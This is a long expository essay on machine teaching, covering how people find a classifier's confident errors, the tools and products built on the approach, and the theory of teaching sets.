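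Many classifiers give each page a score between 0 and 1 and output "yes" if the score is above 0.5. Uncertainty sampling, one of the most common forms of active learning, shows the teacher the pages with scores closest to 0.5. The model's accuracy on these pages is close to chance, so many of its answers will be wrong.

Uncertainty sampling fails when the model lacks a feature. With the word "garden" as its only feature, the gardening classifier gives every page without that word the same score. Nearly all of those pages are about football, tax or the weather, so with enough labels, training would push their score down to, say, 0.02. The guide to repotting a juniper doesn't contain the word either, so it would also score 0.02, and uncertainty sampling would show it to the teacher among the last pages. She could label ambiguous pages for days and only refine how the model treats pages that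 contain "garden".

A score of 0.02 means pages with these feature values have almost always been a "no". The score can't reflect a difference that the features leave out. *AnchorViz* (Chen, Suh and colleagues, 2018) adopts the terms "known unknowns" for errors with low confidence and "unknown unknowns" for errors with high confidence. Unknown unknowns can do more damage, because a developer who sends only doubtful cases to a person for review will never send them.

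Algorithms can look for confident errors directly. Chen and colleagues describe one, by Lakkaraju and others, that divides the data into groups with similar features and scores and then searches for groups where confident errors are concentrated. It still assumes that automatically extracted features, such as word counts, can distinguish the errors.

### Searching by meaning

A teacher who searches the sampling set herself doesn't depend on the model's features. She can find recipes for insects by searching for "source of proteins", which is related to recipes but doesn't describe a typical one. Simard and colleagues suggest combining such a query with the model's score, for example by searching for "nutrition proteins" among the pages that the current classifier rates low. The gardening teacher could search for "pruning" among the rejected pages. Any page about growing plants in the results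 is an error, even if the model rejected it with high confidence.

The teacher's results depend on which searches she thinks of. For *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification* (2022), Levonian, Lee and colleagues asked five data scientists for queries that would find particular kinds of Amazon reviews. Most of the queries worked, and the median query raised the share of relevant reviews by ten percentage points. But "cinema" and "rotten tomatoes" found no reviews of films or television programmes in the researchers' collection.

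ICE therefore combined searching with sampling. The teacher began with a search, because there was no model yet to choose examples. Once a model had been trained, the system selected pages it scored as fairly likely to be positive, since the great majority of pages have almost no chance of belonging to a rare category. It filled in the predicted labels, and the teacher corrected the wrong ones. She could return to searching at any time. The system could scan the scores of 35 million pages in under a quarter of a second, so she could try many queries without losing her train of thought.

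To test ICE, members of the team that developed it each chose a familiar category from the Open Directory Project, a web directory organised by volunteers, and built a classifier from scratch. They compared these classifiers with others that learned from all 330,398 labelled training pages and used 10,000 words and phrases as features. In the table, recall is the share of relevant pages that a classifier finds when 80% of the pages it accepts are correct.

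| | Cooking | Mathematics | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pages | 8% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| Hours of teaching | 6.87 | 5.42 | 2.64 |
| Labels from the teacher | 767 | 588 | 406 |
| Features from the teacher | 68 | 66 | 32 |
| Recall with ICE | 90% | 31% | 43% |
| Recall with all labels | 93% | 50% | 82% |

The cooking result is impressive for less than a day's work. The paper claims more generally that the teachers' classifiers matched the traditional ones, especially at high precision, but at this level of precision the claim holds only for cooking. The video-games classifier found about half as many pages as the traditional one. Its teacher spent the least time, so the rarity of the category may not be the cause.

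Vocabulary was part of the problem. The teacher didn't know that a "clan" can be a group of people who play video games together, and the classifier missed a number of pages about clans. When the researchers kept the teachers' labels but replaced their hand-made word lists with the 10,000 standard features, the classifiers improved. The labelled pages evidently contained useful words that the teachers hadn't listed.

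### Dividing the search between teacher and machine

*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) shows what the teacher and the learner each contribute to the search. In one example, which extends the cut-off problem to a range, the learner has to find an interval between 0 and 1. Numbers inside the interval are positive and the rest are negative.

Suppose the interval is 0.01 wide and the learner must locate it to within 0.001. An active learner that has never seen a positive example can only try points on an increasingly fine grid (1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on), and it may need up to 200 queries to land inside the interval. It can then find the two ends by repeated halving, which takes about 22 more queries. If a teacher supplies one positive example at the start, the learner can skip the grid search.

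Suh and colleagues call the first phase "blind search" and compare small positive regions to islands. Insect recipes are one such region. The machine is poor at finding these regions but very good at tracing their boundaries, whereas a person who knows that a region exists can point to it.

A person who chooses every example can also do very badly. She may keep adding examples that tell the learner nothing new, or stop too soon, so there is no upper limit on the number of labels she might need. Suh and colleagues propose that the teacher first give at most as many examples as the smallest teaching set contains, and that active learning then take over until the learner has learned the target. A successful active learner's queries and their answers form a teaching set, so the smallest teaching set has no more examples than active learning needs alone. The total is therefore at most twice what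 active learning needs alone, even if the teacher's examples are useless.

They tested this on 481 workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had to teach an imaginary robot which car prices were acceptable. In one task the robot had to learn a maximum price, and in the other a range. Suh and colleagues left out 59 people who gave a wrong label. These are the results for workers who received no training in how to teach:

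| | Maximum price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest teaching set | 2 | 4 |
| Labels when the computer chose every example | 14 | 26 |
| Average labels when the teacher went first | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Teachers who stopped too early when they chose every example | 15 of 38 | 22 of 37 |

The last row is the most worrying, because these people knew the target to the dollar and still often stopped before their examples had determined it. Some misunderstood what information the robot already had. One worker hoped that it "understands ranges" but had no way to be sure. Teachers seem unlikely to be better at judging when to stop on a real task, where they don't know everything the target includes.

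The experiment also shows that labels don't all take the same effort. In the price-range task, workers gave 17.3 labels a minute when the computer chose the examples and 2.8 when they chose their own, so both methods took about a minute in total. Across both tasks, workers made more mistakes on the computer's examples than on their own (4% against 2.2%), perhaps because they paid less attention to the computer's.

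A car buyer with a price range in mind knows about every island, but the gardening teacher may never have heard of growing moss in jars. In that case, neither she nor the machine has a good way to find that island. Tools from the same research group tried to help by changing what the teacher sees.

### Making errors visible

A summary such as "92% accuracy" doesn't show a teacher which predictions to correct. Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) observed in *ModelTracker* that people usually have to stop building a model to analyse its errors, which discourages them from basing their next step on what went wrong. Their tool combines the information from many standard statistics and graphs in one interactive display, which also shows how the model does on individual examples and lets the teacher open an error directly. But software can mark a prediction as wrong only by comparing it with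 a label, so such a display can't reveal errors among pages that nobody has labelled.

AnchorViz deals with those pages. It shows them as points inside a circle, and the teacher places "anchors" on the edge. An anchor is one or more example pages that stand for a concept, such as restaurant menus. The more words a page shares with an anchor, the closer it moves to it. If *v*ₖ is the position of anchor *k* and *s*ₖ is the page's similarity to it, the page appears at

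position = Σₖ (*s*ₖ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ) *v*ₖ

A teacher might place a menu anchor at the right edge and a recipe anchor at the left. A page with similarity 0.6 to the menus and 0.2 to the recipes has weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so it appears halfway between the centre and the menu anchor. Each page's colour shows the model's prediction. If the model accepts this page as a recipe, the page stands out among the rejected menus around it, even if the model was entirely confident.

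Chen and colleagues give the example of a food blogger who does this and discovers pages from catering companies. She labels them negative, turns them into a new anchor and looks for other errors nearby. The anchors work like the groups in structured labelling, but they also attract pages she hasn't seen yet.

To test the tool, the researchers weakened a classifier for cooking pages. They removed 25 of its 37 features, reduced each of the other 12 to a single word or phrase, and took out the training examples it got wrong. The classifier was then 100% accurate on its training set, so it would look finished to a teacher, but 75.8% accurate on a test set. Sixteen employees of a large software company had 20 minutes to find varied errors among 3,691 unlabelled pages, of which the model got 943 (25.5%) wrong. The researchers retrained the model on each of these 943 pages separately. The error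 remained for 886 of them, and the researchers counted these as feature blindness.

Of the pages that uncertainty sampling selected, 47.8% were errors. But only 8.7% of its selections were cases of feature blindness, as one would expect from the juniper example. Feature blindness therefore made up less than a fifth of the errors it found, compared with 94% of the errors in the whole pool. Participants found an average of 40.9 errors, and all but one had a higher rate than any of the automatic methods, both for errors in general and for feature blindness.

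Participants also saw patterns. One noticed that the pages the model labelled as cooking looked correct, but that it wrongly rejected other cooking pages, mostly lists of recipes and wordy instructions. Another realised that "squash" could be a vegetable or a sport. Observations like these suggest a feature to add, which a list of ambiguous pages rarely does.

The evidence that this led to better models is much weaker. When the researchers restored the original 37 features and retrained the classifier with what each participant had found, all sixteen resulting models beat the one from uncertainty sampling, but only three beat random sampling. Chen and colleagues point out that the test set may not contain the concepts participants discovered. For instance, it had no insect recipes, though the unlabelled pages did. I think the study's design matters more. A quarter of all pages were misclassified,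 so picking pages at random would turn up an error every four pages on average. The study therefore hardly tested the rare errors for which semantic search is supposed to be necessary.

The anchors also made only some errors easy to see. On average, about 13% of the errors in the pool lay near anchors of the opposite class. The researchers had planned a comparison with a group that used uncertainty sampling, but dropped it after a pilot showed that participants needed much of their time just to learn the tool and the category. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), a later paper with a second study, reports that early in training, users of the tool built classifiers comparable to those from uncertainty sampling and keyword search. They needed fewer labels, and their features generalised better.

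### When uncertainty sampling works

Levonian and colleagues viewed uncertainty sampling more favourably. They simulated a user who labels 200 Amazon reviews in batches of ten, repeated each simulation 100 times and tested the resulting classifiers on 10,000 other reviews. In one task the classifier had to recognise book reviews, which made up a quarter of the collection. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1. A typical run reached 0.91 with uncertainty sampling and 0.83 with random sampling. Starting with one search and then sampling at random gave 0.84.

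The difference from the AnchorViz study is probably due to the features. Levonian and colleagues gave their classifier the outputs of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, which distinguish reviews in hundreds of ways, whereas Chen and colleagues' classifier had only twelve words and phrases as features. If a model already has the features it needs, most of its errors are boundary errors in Meek's sense, caused by a lack of labels near the boundary. Now that developers often start from a pretrained network, Simard and his co-authors' dismissal of uncertainty sampling as "trivial and uninteresting" seems too sweeping.

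Search still helped when the category was rare. Film and television reviews made up about 6% of the collection, and an initial search for positive examples substantially improved the classifier for them. The search made little difference in the three tasks with more common categories. This agrees with the theory of blind search, because random batches soon include a book review but may not include a film review for some time.

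The simulations also measured how far the labelled examples can mislead a teacher about her model's accuracy. To estimate F1, the researchers held back some of the labelled reviews in turn and tested the classifier on them. Uncertainty sampling collects mostly difficult reviews, and after 200 labels the estimate was more than 0.1 below the true value in three of the four tasks, which might lead a teacher to abandon a good model. In the film and television task the estimate was too high throughout, so she might trust a bad one.

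One remedy is to choose two reviews in each batch of ten at random and estimate performance from those alone. This reduces the bias, but after 200 labels it leaves only 40 reviews to measure with, so the estimate varies a lot. In practice, the teacher needs to label two collections, one of errors to learn from and a random one to measure with.

### Searching with the help of software and language models

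Software can look for patterns among the errors even if the teacher doesn't suspect any. *iSEA* (2022) presents a tool that automatically finds the groups of inputs on which a language-processing model has the highest error rates. A group may consist of all inputs that contain the word "delicious", or all that contain any of "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy". The user can edit these groups or define new ones. The software needs labels to calculate error rates, so it works best for making sense of errors in a labelled test set.

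Some of the groups will arise by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs regardless of their words, and a word occurs in five inputs. The chance that the model is wrong on at least three of the five is a little under 1%. Among 10,000 such words, about 86 would have an error rate of 60% or more by chance. A teacher who acted on all of them would add many useless features, so she should look for new examples of a group before acting on it.

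Large language models can help fill gaps in the teacher's knowledge. She can describe her concept and ask a model for kinds of page she may have forgotten, or for words that people in the field use. A current model would almost certainly have suggested "clan" to the video-games teacher. She can also have the model write test pages, such as ten gardening guides that never use the word "garden", run her classifier on them and ask for more pages like the ones the classifier gets wrong. In automated auditing, one model writes the queries, reads the outputs of the model under test and reports suspected errors. Developers call this red-teaming when the aim is to provoke harmful behaviour.

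These methods can produce many errors, but a page that a language model wrote is not evidence that such pages occur. The teacher can check by searching the sampling set for real pages that resemble it. The label can also be wrong, because a model asked to write a gardening guide may produce something she wouldn't count as one. A more serious problem can arise if the classifier uses features from a similar language model. Both may then miss the same distinctions, and the audit would find no errors even though the classifier makes them.

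### Errors the teacher cannot recognise alone

All of this assumes that the teacher can recognize errors. That is reasonable for gardening pages but not for a long program or a summary of a 200-page report, where a mistake may take hours to find. A language model can act as a critic by reading the output and writing down what seems wrong with it. The teacher can check a specific objection in a minute, such as that the summary gives a trial 300 patients while page 112 of the report gives it 30. If the critic only objects that the summary is "somewhat misleading", she still has to find the error herself.

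Critics also object to correct work, and how much this matters depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and a critic objects to 80% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 40 justified objections and 95 false alarms, so about 30% of its objections are right, and it misses ten errors. If only one summary in 1,000 is faulty, only about one in 126 of the same critic's objections is right. That is still about eight times the rate of finding errors by checking summaries at random, but few people would keep reading carefully after a hundred false alarms.

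A more sensitive critic usually finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. A developer can measure both effects by inserting known errors into some correct outputs, then counting how many of those errors the critic finds and how often it flags the unaltered outputs. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes itself, so this test probably overestimates the share of real errors the critic would find.

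False alarms do the most harm when the teacher can't refute them. If she accepts a plausible but mistaken objection, she changes a correct output and adds a wrong label to the training set. She would do better to mark the case "undecided" until she can check it against the source.

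## Products built this way and what user studies measured

Microsoft built the teaching loop into several tools, starting with ones for text. PICL, which Microsoft Research began in April 2015, combined searching, labelling, editing features and reviewing errors in one interface. According to Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)*, the teacher starts with at least one feature and a query that finds a few positive and negative pages for her to label. The system then automatically trains a model and scores the remaining pages. A status bar shows which of her changes are not yet included in the current model.

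Once PICL has a model, it fills in the model's predicted label for each page, as ICE did, and the teacher corrects the wrong ones. This saves time and helps her see where the model is weak. PICL sets aside some of the labelled pages to estimate how well the model will do on new ones. That estimate may be too low, because Levonian and colleagues found that a set of difficult examples can make a good classifier look much worse than it is.

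Microsoft also used the approach to build entity extractors for Bing Local, its search for nearby businesses. An entity extractor picks out particular items in a text, such as a street address, instead of classifying the whole text.

LUIS brought machine teaching to customers outside Microsoft. Chatbot developers used it to turn short messages into data a program can act on. For "move my appointment to Friday", it might return the intent "reschedule" and the entity "Friday". Riham Mansour, who managed its engineering, said in Microsoft Research's *Machine teaching, LUIS and the democratization of custom AI* (2019) that the work had begun with the machine teaching group almost five years earlier. They wanted to reach people without machine learning expertise and, in many cases, without data.

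In Microsoft's 2019 article, Mansour said a company could teach LUIS to recognize a customer's question about a bill with four or five examples, plus the features and keywords that matter in its field, instead of collecting every way a customer might ask. UPS, Progressive Insurance and Telefonica were among the companies that used LUIS for customer-service bots. Mansour was describing her own product, and she gave no accuracy figures in the article.

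### Correcting logged conversations

A customer-service chatbot needs a component that decides what to do next, called a dialogue manager. Companies often write it as a flow chart, which is easy to read but works badly when a customer changes the subject or answers in unexpected words. Shukla, Liden and colleagues (2020), in *Conversation Learner*, presented a tool that converts the flow chart into a neural network and lets its author correct the network's mistakes:

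1. The author draws a flow chart in an ordinary editor.
2. The software generates a sample conversation for every path through the chart and trains the network on these conversations. It turns the chart's conditions into rules that block certain actions in certain situations.
3. People use the chatbot, and the system logs their conversations.
4. The author opens a conversation that failed and corrects it. She can fix an entity that the system misread, choose a different action for that point in the conversation or write a new action.
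5. The system retrains, and human judges compare versions on recorded conversations.

Shukla and colleagues tested the tool on 3,000 conversations from Microsoft's customer support, covering language settings, fonts and sign-in problems. The judges compared it with the existing rule-based system without knowing which was which:

| Judges' rating of Conversation Learner | Before teaching | After 3 to 5 teaching examples |
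|---|---|---|
| Same as the rule-based system | 2,749 | 2,562 |
| Better | 136 | 414 |
| Worse | 115 | 24 |

Before teaching, the judges preferred the network in 54% of the conversations where they saw a difference, compared with 95% afterwards. The researchers chose examples of common problems, such as customers repeating themselves or asking follow-up questions, so each correction could improve many conversations.

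Using recordings limited the test. Once the new system replied differently from the old one, the customer's next recorded line no longer fit, so the judges could compare replies only up to that point and couldn't see whether the customer would have solved the problem. Shukla and colleagues also write that machine teaching needs considerably fewer examples than traditional machine learning. Their published figures don't measure this, because the rule-based system they used for comparison doesn't learn from examples.

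### Splitting control tasks into concepts

Project Bonsai, which grew out of a company Microsoft bought in 2018, applied the name "machine teaching" to industrial control. Engineers used it to build controllers, which Microsoft called "brains", and wrote the brains' lesson plans in the programming language Inkling. Microsoft (2021) added "concepts", which divided a problem into pieces so that one brain could learn several skills. An engineer might teach a chemical reactor's brain to heat the mixture, hold it at a steady temperature and cool it down as three separate skills. A "selector" would then choose between the skills according to the conditions in the reactor.

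This is decomposition much as Simard described it, but the correction loop was different. The brain learned from rewards in simulation. An engineer could step through a practice run and see that the brain had started cooling too late. She would then usually change the lesson plan, the goal or the division into concepts and retrain the brain, instead of marking that action as wrong and supplying the right one.

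Microsoft offered Bonsai to subject experts without a background in AI. Its example was the chemicals company SCG, but an AI lead engineer described that project and said his team had written code for it. Microsoft also taught the approach in a course, *Machine Teaching for Autonomous AI*, which included standard designs for brains. The engineers' involvement and the course both fit Simard's expectation that people would have to learn how to decompose a task.

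In February 2023 Microsoft laid off a team of about 100 people that was reportedly known internally as Project Bonsai, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023). The team was only about four months old, so it is unclear how closely it matched the group behind the Bonsai platform. Microsoft had shut Bonsai down by October, according to *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener, 2023). Greener suggests that the company's partnership with OpenAI had drawn attention away from Bonsai, which is plausible, but Microsoft did not give this as a reason.

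### Novices and experts on the same task

Simard and colleagues promised that people without training in machine learning could run the loop themselves. Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos tested this in two studies, reported in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). They used MATE, a tool with functions similar to PICL's, and a pool of 90,000 news articles and blog posts.

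In the first study, researchers watched six experts spend 35 minutes teaching a classifier to recognise articles about films and television. The experts came from the group that had developed the method, and that group had only about ten experienced teachers. Most began with keyword searches for positive examples, and some then sampled at random to find varied negative ones. The experts labelled articles near the model's decision boundary until it separated the two classes clearly, and then looked for articles that would "break" the model.

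None of the six experts followed Algorithm 1 strictly. They didn't fix every training error as it appeared, and they generally tolerated errors on up to about a fifth of their labels. If the model classified a political press release as a film article, they would add a feature for politics. Only one expert stopped to test the model on unseen articles. All six said this step was important, but they had neglected it because of the time limit.

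For the second study, Wall and colleagues turned the experts' habits into on-screen prompts. Examples included a prompt to label ten articles the model classified with low confidence and another to write a feature explaining an article the model had wrongly rejected. The researchers recruited 24 novices, who watched about 15 minutes of training videos and had to pass a quiz. Each then had 45 minutes to build a classifier for travel articles. A researcher manually sent prompts to half of them, following fixed rules. Three experts did the same task for comparison.

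| | Experts | Novices with prompts | Novices without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Average labels | 91 | 72 | 64 |
| Average features | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Average keywords in those features | 131 | 61 | 70 |
| Median F1 score | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With twelve people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect (about 1.2 standard deviations), so the prompts may still have helped a little. Novices with prompts rated the task as less mentally demanding (a median of 3.5 out of 7, against 5), but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.09).

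The novices were not far behind the experts, as Wall and colleagues conclude, but all the scores were low. If the dataset's eight categories were the same size, a classifier that labeled every article as travel would have perfect recall and 12.5% precision, for an F1 score of 0.22. The typical novice without prompts did no better than that. The researchers hadn't expected good models after 45 minutes, and the scores may understate the models' quality if the reference labels were based on the type of website rather than the individual article. Even so, the study shows only that novices can operate the loop, and whether they can build a useful classifier with it remains unproven.

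Novices who created more features tended to build worse models (r = −0.47, p = 0.02). Wall and colleagues think these models probably overfitted the training data, which would contradict the 2017 paper's claim that features chosen by a person are immune to over-training. But the novices could also have kept adding features because their models were doing badly.

### How people think about a model they teach

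Non-experts who build models with ordinary tools often don't diagnose errors at all. For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018), Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 people with no formal training in machine learning who were building models for their own purposes. They also interviewed 10 professional consultants and surveyed 98 other non-experts.

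Most of the non-experts saw adding more data as the only way to improve a model. Almost all of them judged a model by its percentage accuracy alone, and some put models into use without realising that the models might be biased or overfitted. The consultants started with a simple model and changed one part at a time, so they would know the cause if something broke.

Algorithm 1 could help the non-experts, because it shows when another example won't repair an error. But its repair for feature blindness requires the kind of knowledge they found hardest to provide. Many didn't understand what a feature was, or thought of it as something concrete, such as a column in a spreadsheet. One software engineer spent a week on features and concluded that they were useless. Nearly everyone in the survey could program, so a lawyer or a nurse might well have more trouble.

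Yang and colleagues proposed a design called "test-driven machine teaching" to address these problems, but hadn't yet tested it with users. Before training a model, the user picks examples and states the correct output for each. The tool warns her if the selection is one-sided, for instance if all the examples are positive, and later shows her how the model does on each one.

People also have theories about how a model learns, even when researchers ask them not to. In the role-play studies by Ramos and colleagues, 20 people each spent 45 minutes teaching a pretend system to label documents as business, food or both. In a separate study, participants spent 60 minutes teaching one to find things in images, such as a person riding a bicycle. Many of them wrote rules, such as labeling a document "food" if certain keywords appeared more than five times. Others weighted their evidence by marking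 words with stars or writing that a set of words made a label 90% certain.

Such beliefs could mislead a teacher using real software. MATE takes keyword lists as features, not rules, and the learning algorithm sets the weight of each list. Some participants also considered "money" too general to be useful because it could occur in both kinds of document. A classifier can combine many such weak clues, so a teacher who leaves them out withholds useful information.

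In *Understanding and Supporting Knowledge Decomposition for Machine Teaching* (2020), Ng, Suh and Ramos studied what kinds of knowledge people teach a text classifier and where they get stuck. Researchers knew little about this at the time, although machine teaching relies on it. Based on what they observed, the three suggested new tools that could help teachers identify and express useful knowledge.

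*Addressing UX Practitioners’ Challenges in Designing ML Applications* reports a University of Washington study in which 27 participants, most of them early-career designers, spent 90 minutes planning an app to classify pictures of food. They trained the classifier themselves with Google's Teachable Machine, which learns from labelled pictures and doesn't let users enter features. In interviews afterwards, they could connect what the model did to users' needs and foresee some ethical risks. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of this came from training a model and how much from spending 90 minutes thinking about one. It also didn't measure how good the participants' classifiers were.

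### Equal hours of teaching and labelling

None of these studies gave one group the full teaching loop and another group ordinary labelling for the same number of hours. Wall and colleagues chose not to compare MATE with other tools. The ICE experiment compared its classifiers with conventional ones, but the conventional ones learned from far more labels than anyone could produce in a few hours.

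A fair test would measure what the same person could have achieved by labelling alone. The cooking teacher in the ICE experiment spent 6.87 hours on labels and features. Someone labelling ten pages a minute could have produced about 4,100 labels in that time, and a pretrained network trained on that many labels would be a strong baseline. In Levonian and colleagues' simulations, 200 labels were enough to train a good classifier for book reviews, a fairly common category.

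For a very rare category, labelling pages at random would probably work less well than machine teaching, because 4,100 random pages might not include a single relevant one. But search alone might solve that problem, so a good experiment would need a third group that could search and label but not add features. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the extra forms of knowledge that distinguish machine teaching from labelling are worth the effort.

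There is also little independent evidence. Ramos, Suh, Ghorashi and Meek were among the researchers who proposed the method with Simard in 2017, and at least one of these four worked on every user study above except the one with designers. These teams reported unflattering results, including the low F1 scores and the prompts that made no clear difference, but they also built the tools, chose the tasks and trained the participants. The teaching and model-building studies mostly concern text classification, and their hands-on sessions had a few dozen participants at most.

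### From teaching tools to written instructions

Microsoft stopped accepting new LUIS projects in October 2022 and planned to end the service in September 2025, but gave customers until 31 March 2026 after they asked for more time (Fraser, 2025, *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality*). According to Microsoft's documentation, all requests to LUIS have failed since that date.

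Microsoft announced the retirement of LUIS in 2022, and the cut-off for new projects came a month before the release of ChatGPT, so language models that follow plain instructions were probably not the original reason. The replacement at that point was conversational language understanding (CLU), which still learned from labelled examples but used a pretrained multilingual network. Microsoft claimed in *General availability* that this made CLU significantly more accurate than LUIS. A pretrained network already has many of the features that a LUIS developer would have had to supply.

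By 2025 CLU had an option called Quick Deploy, which relies on instructions to a large language model and needs no training. A developer can now get a working classifier without labelling anything, which removes much of the need for a tool that makes labelling efficient.

In one respect this is what Simard wanted, because a language model can use a company's labelling guidelines directly instead of inferring them from thousands of labels. The gardening teacher could write "accept pages that help people grow plants, but not pages that invite them to visit a garden", and that sentence would largely replace her botanical-garden classifier.

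Microsoft's products still let developers decompose a task into smaller parts. A developer can build one Conversational Language Understanding (CLU) project for bills and another for repairs, then use an "orchestration" project to send each message to the right one. Microsoft has carried this feature over to its newer platform, Foundry, and plans to close the older portal, Language Studio, in March 2027.

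People who instruct a language model still have to read its answers, find the bad ones and decide what to change. They also need a saved set of test cases, much as Yang and colleagues proposed, because a new sentence in the instructions can cause errors in answers that used to be right. Keeping old versions of the instructions serves the same purpose as Simard's version control for labels and features.

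Errors have become harder to diagnose. With Algorithm 1, an error that remains after retraining points the teacher to a wrong label or a missing feature. After rewriting an instruction, the teacher can't tell from a remaining error what went wrong. If the model still answers "no" for the guide to repotting a juniper, it may have misinterpreted the new sentence, given more weight to another one or failed to connect bonsai with gardening.

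## What a teacher can achieve by seeing only behaviour

Someone who rewrites an instruction for a language model can judge the change only by the model's new answers. Learning theorists have proved how many examples a teacher in this position has to give, and how many answers she has to check, before she can be sure that a model is right.

### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

The learner's inputs come from a finite collection X, such as a million web pages. The learner picks its model from a *hypothesis class* H, a set of functions that each label every input 0 or 1. These functions are called *hypotheses*, and one of them is the teacher's target. The teacher gives the learner labelled examples, and the learner picks any hypothesis that agrees with them all. A *teaching set* is a set of labelled examples that only the target agrees with, so a learner given one must pick the target.

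*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measured how hard a concept is to teach by the size of its smallest teaching set. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the largest such size among its concepts.

When the concept is a cut-off on a line, a teacher who knows the cut-off can teach it with two examples, the nearest numbers in X on either side. These form a teaching set because any cut-off that labels X differently gets at least one of them wrong.

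Conjunctions are concepts that require several features to have particular values, such as pages that mention soil and don't mention tickets. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives Goldman and Kearns's result that if *r* of the *n* features matter, the teaching dimension is the smaller of *r* + 2 and *n* + 1. Two positive examples that agree on the relevant features and differ on all the others show that the others don't matter. One negative example for each relevant feature, identical to a positive example except for that feature, then shows that the feature does matter. If three of 100 features matter, five examples are enough.

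Other classes are much harder to teach. Suppose the target labels everything 0 and, for each input in X, one other hypothesis labels only that input 1. Each example rules out only the one hypothesis that is wrong about it, so the smallest teaching set is all of X. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) proved that small logical formulas built from AND and OR can need exponentially many examples. He also found a natural class for which computing the best examples is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist.

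### Teaching without knowing the learner

A teacher can work out a teaching set only if she knows H. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) examines the case where she doesn't. It first considers an "oblivious" teacher, who hands over all her examples without watching what the learner does with them.

One might expect her to manage by picking examples close to the boundary between the two labels. The authors show that this can fail, using decision stumps, which are classifiers that compare a single feature with a cut-off. Here is their construction with three features:

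| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −A | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| −B | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| −C | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

The learner uses one of the three features, and a cut-off at 0 gives the right labels for any of them. If the teacher knew it was feature 2, she would need only B and −B, which have the values closest to 0 on that feature.

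Suppose she doesn't know, and leaves out B. A learner that uses feature 2 has seen positive examples with the values 2 and 3, so it may put its cut-off at 1.5. That agrees with everything she taught, but it gives B the wrong label. The same argument applies to each of the other inputs, because on some feature each has the value 1 or −1 and is the closest input to 0 on its side. She therefore has to teach all six.

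With *k* possible features, the pattern has 2*k* inputs, and the teacher has to teach every one. If there are half a million possible features, she needs a million examples to teach a concept that would take two if she knew the feature. The way the learner represents the inputs determines which ones lie near the boundary, and she can't see that from the inputs alone.

### Teaching from the learner's mistakes

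The second teacher in the paper works in rounds. She gives some examples, the learner returns a classifier that agrees with everything taught so far, and she queries that classifier to find its mistakes. She still knows only a limit on the size of H.

Dasgupta and colleagues treat the teacher's task as a form of *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. The items are the wrong hypotheses, and each example covers the hypotheses that mislabel it. The teacher doesn't have the list, but Alon and others had published an algorithm for an online version of the problem, in which items arrive one at a time and the algorithm must cover each one as it arrives. Each faulty classifier the learner returns can serve as the next item.

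The resulting procedure works as follows, where δ is the chance of failure that the teacher accepts:

1. She gives every input the weight 1/|X|. She also draws a random threshold for each input from an exponential distribution with rate λ = ln(|H|/δ), which makes most thresholds small.
2. She queries the current classifier on every input and stops if it makes no mistakes.
3. While the weights of the mistaken inputs add up to less than 1, she keeps doubling them. Whenever an input's weight passes its threshold for the first time, she adds that input to her examples.
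4. The learner returns a new classifier, and she goes back to step 2.

An input that the learner keeps getting wrong gains weight quickly, so she soon teaches it.

The proof first bounds the number of doublings. Let *t* be the size of the smallest teaching set. Every wrong classifier mislabels at least one of those *t* inputs, so each doubling doubles the weight of at least one of them. No weight exceeds 2, because the teacher doubles weights only while the total weight of the mistakes is less than 1. Each weight starts at 1/|X|, so it can double at most lg(2|X|) times, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. There are therefore at most *t* lg(2|X|) doublings. Each adds less than 1 to the total weight of all inputs, which starts at 1 and so stays below 1 + *t* lg(2|X|).

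The random thresholds keep the learner from repeatedly returning the same bad classifier. Once the examples a classifier gets wrong have a total weight of at least 1, the chance that the teacher has taught none of them is at most e^(−λ), which equals δ/|H|. Adding this bound over all hypotheses shows that the chance of any such classifier still fitting every taught example is at most δ.

Finally, the chance that she teaches an input during a doubling is at most λ times the weight it gains. The expected number of examples is therefore at most λ times the limit on the total weight:

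(1 + *t* lg(2|X|)) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

If a target has a teaching set of two examples, and there are a million inputs and about a million hypotheses, with δ = 0.1, the first factor is about 42.9 and the second about 16.1. The teacher needs roughly 690 examples, where an oblivious teacher might need a million.

The advantage disappears for small collections. With cut-offs on 1,000 numbers, the formula gives about 211 examples, but with 100 numbers it gives about 113, more than the 100 needed to label them all.

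The figure of 690 also counts only the examples the learner receives. In step 2 the teacher needs the right label for each of the million inputs and may have to compare them with about 40 classifiers in turn, which comes to some 40 million queries. The authors accept that this makes the procedure better for teaching machines than for teaching people. It would also suit few human teachers, since a person with a million correct labels could simply give them all to the algorithm.

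### Shrinking a training set

But a program that already has the labels can act as the teacher and use the procedure to find a small subset of a training set that can replace the full set. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this with support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on some of the training points, called *support vectors*.

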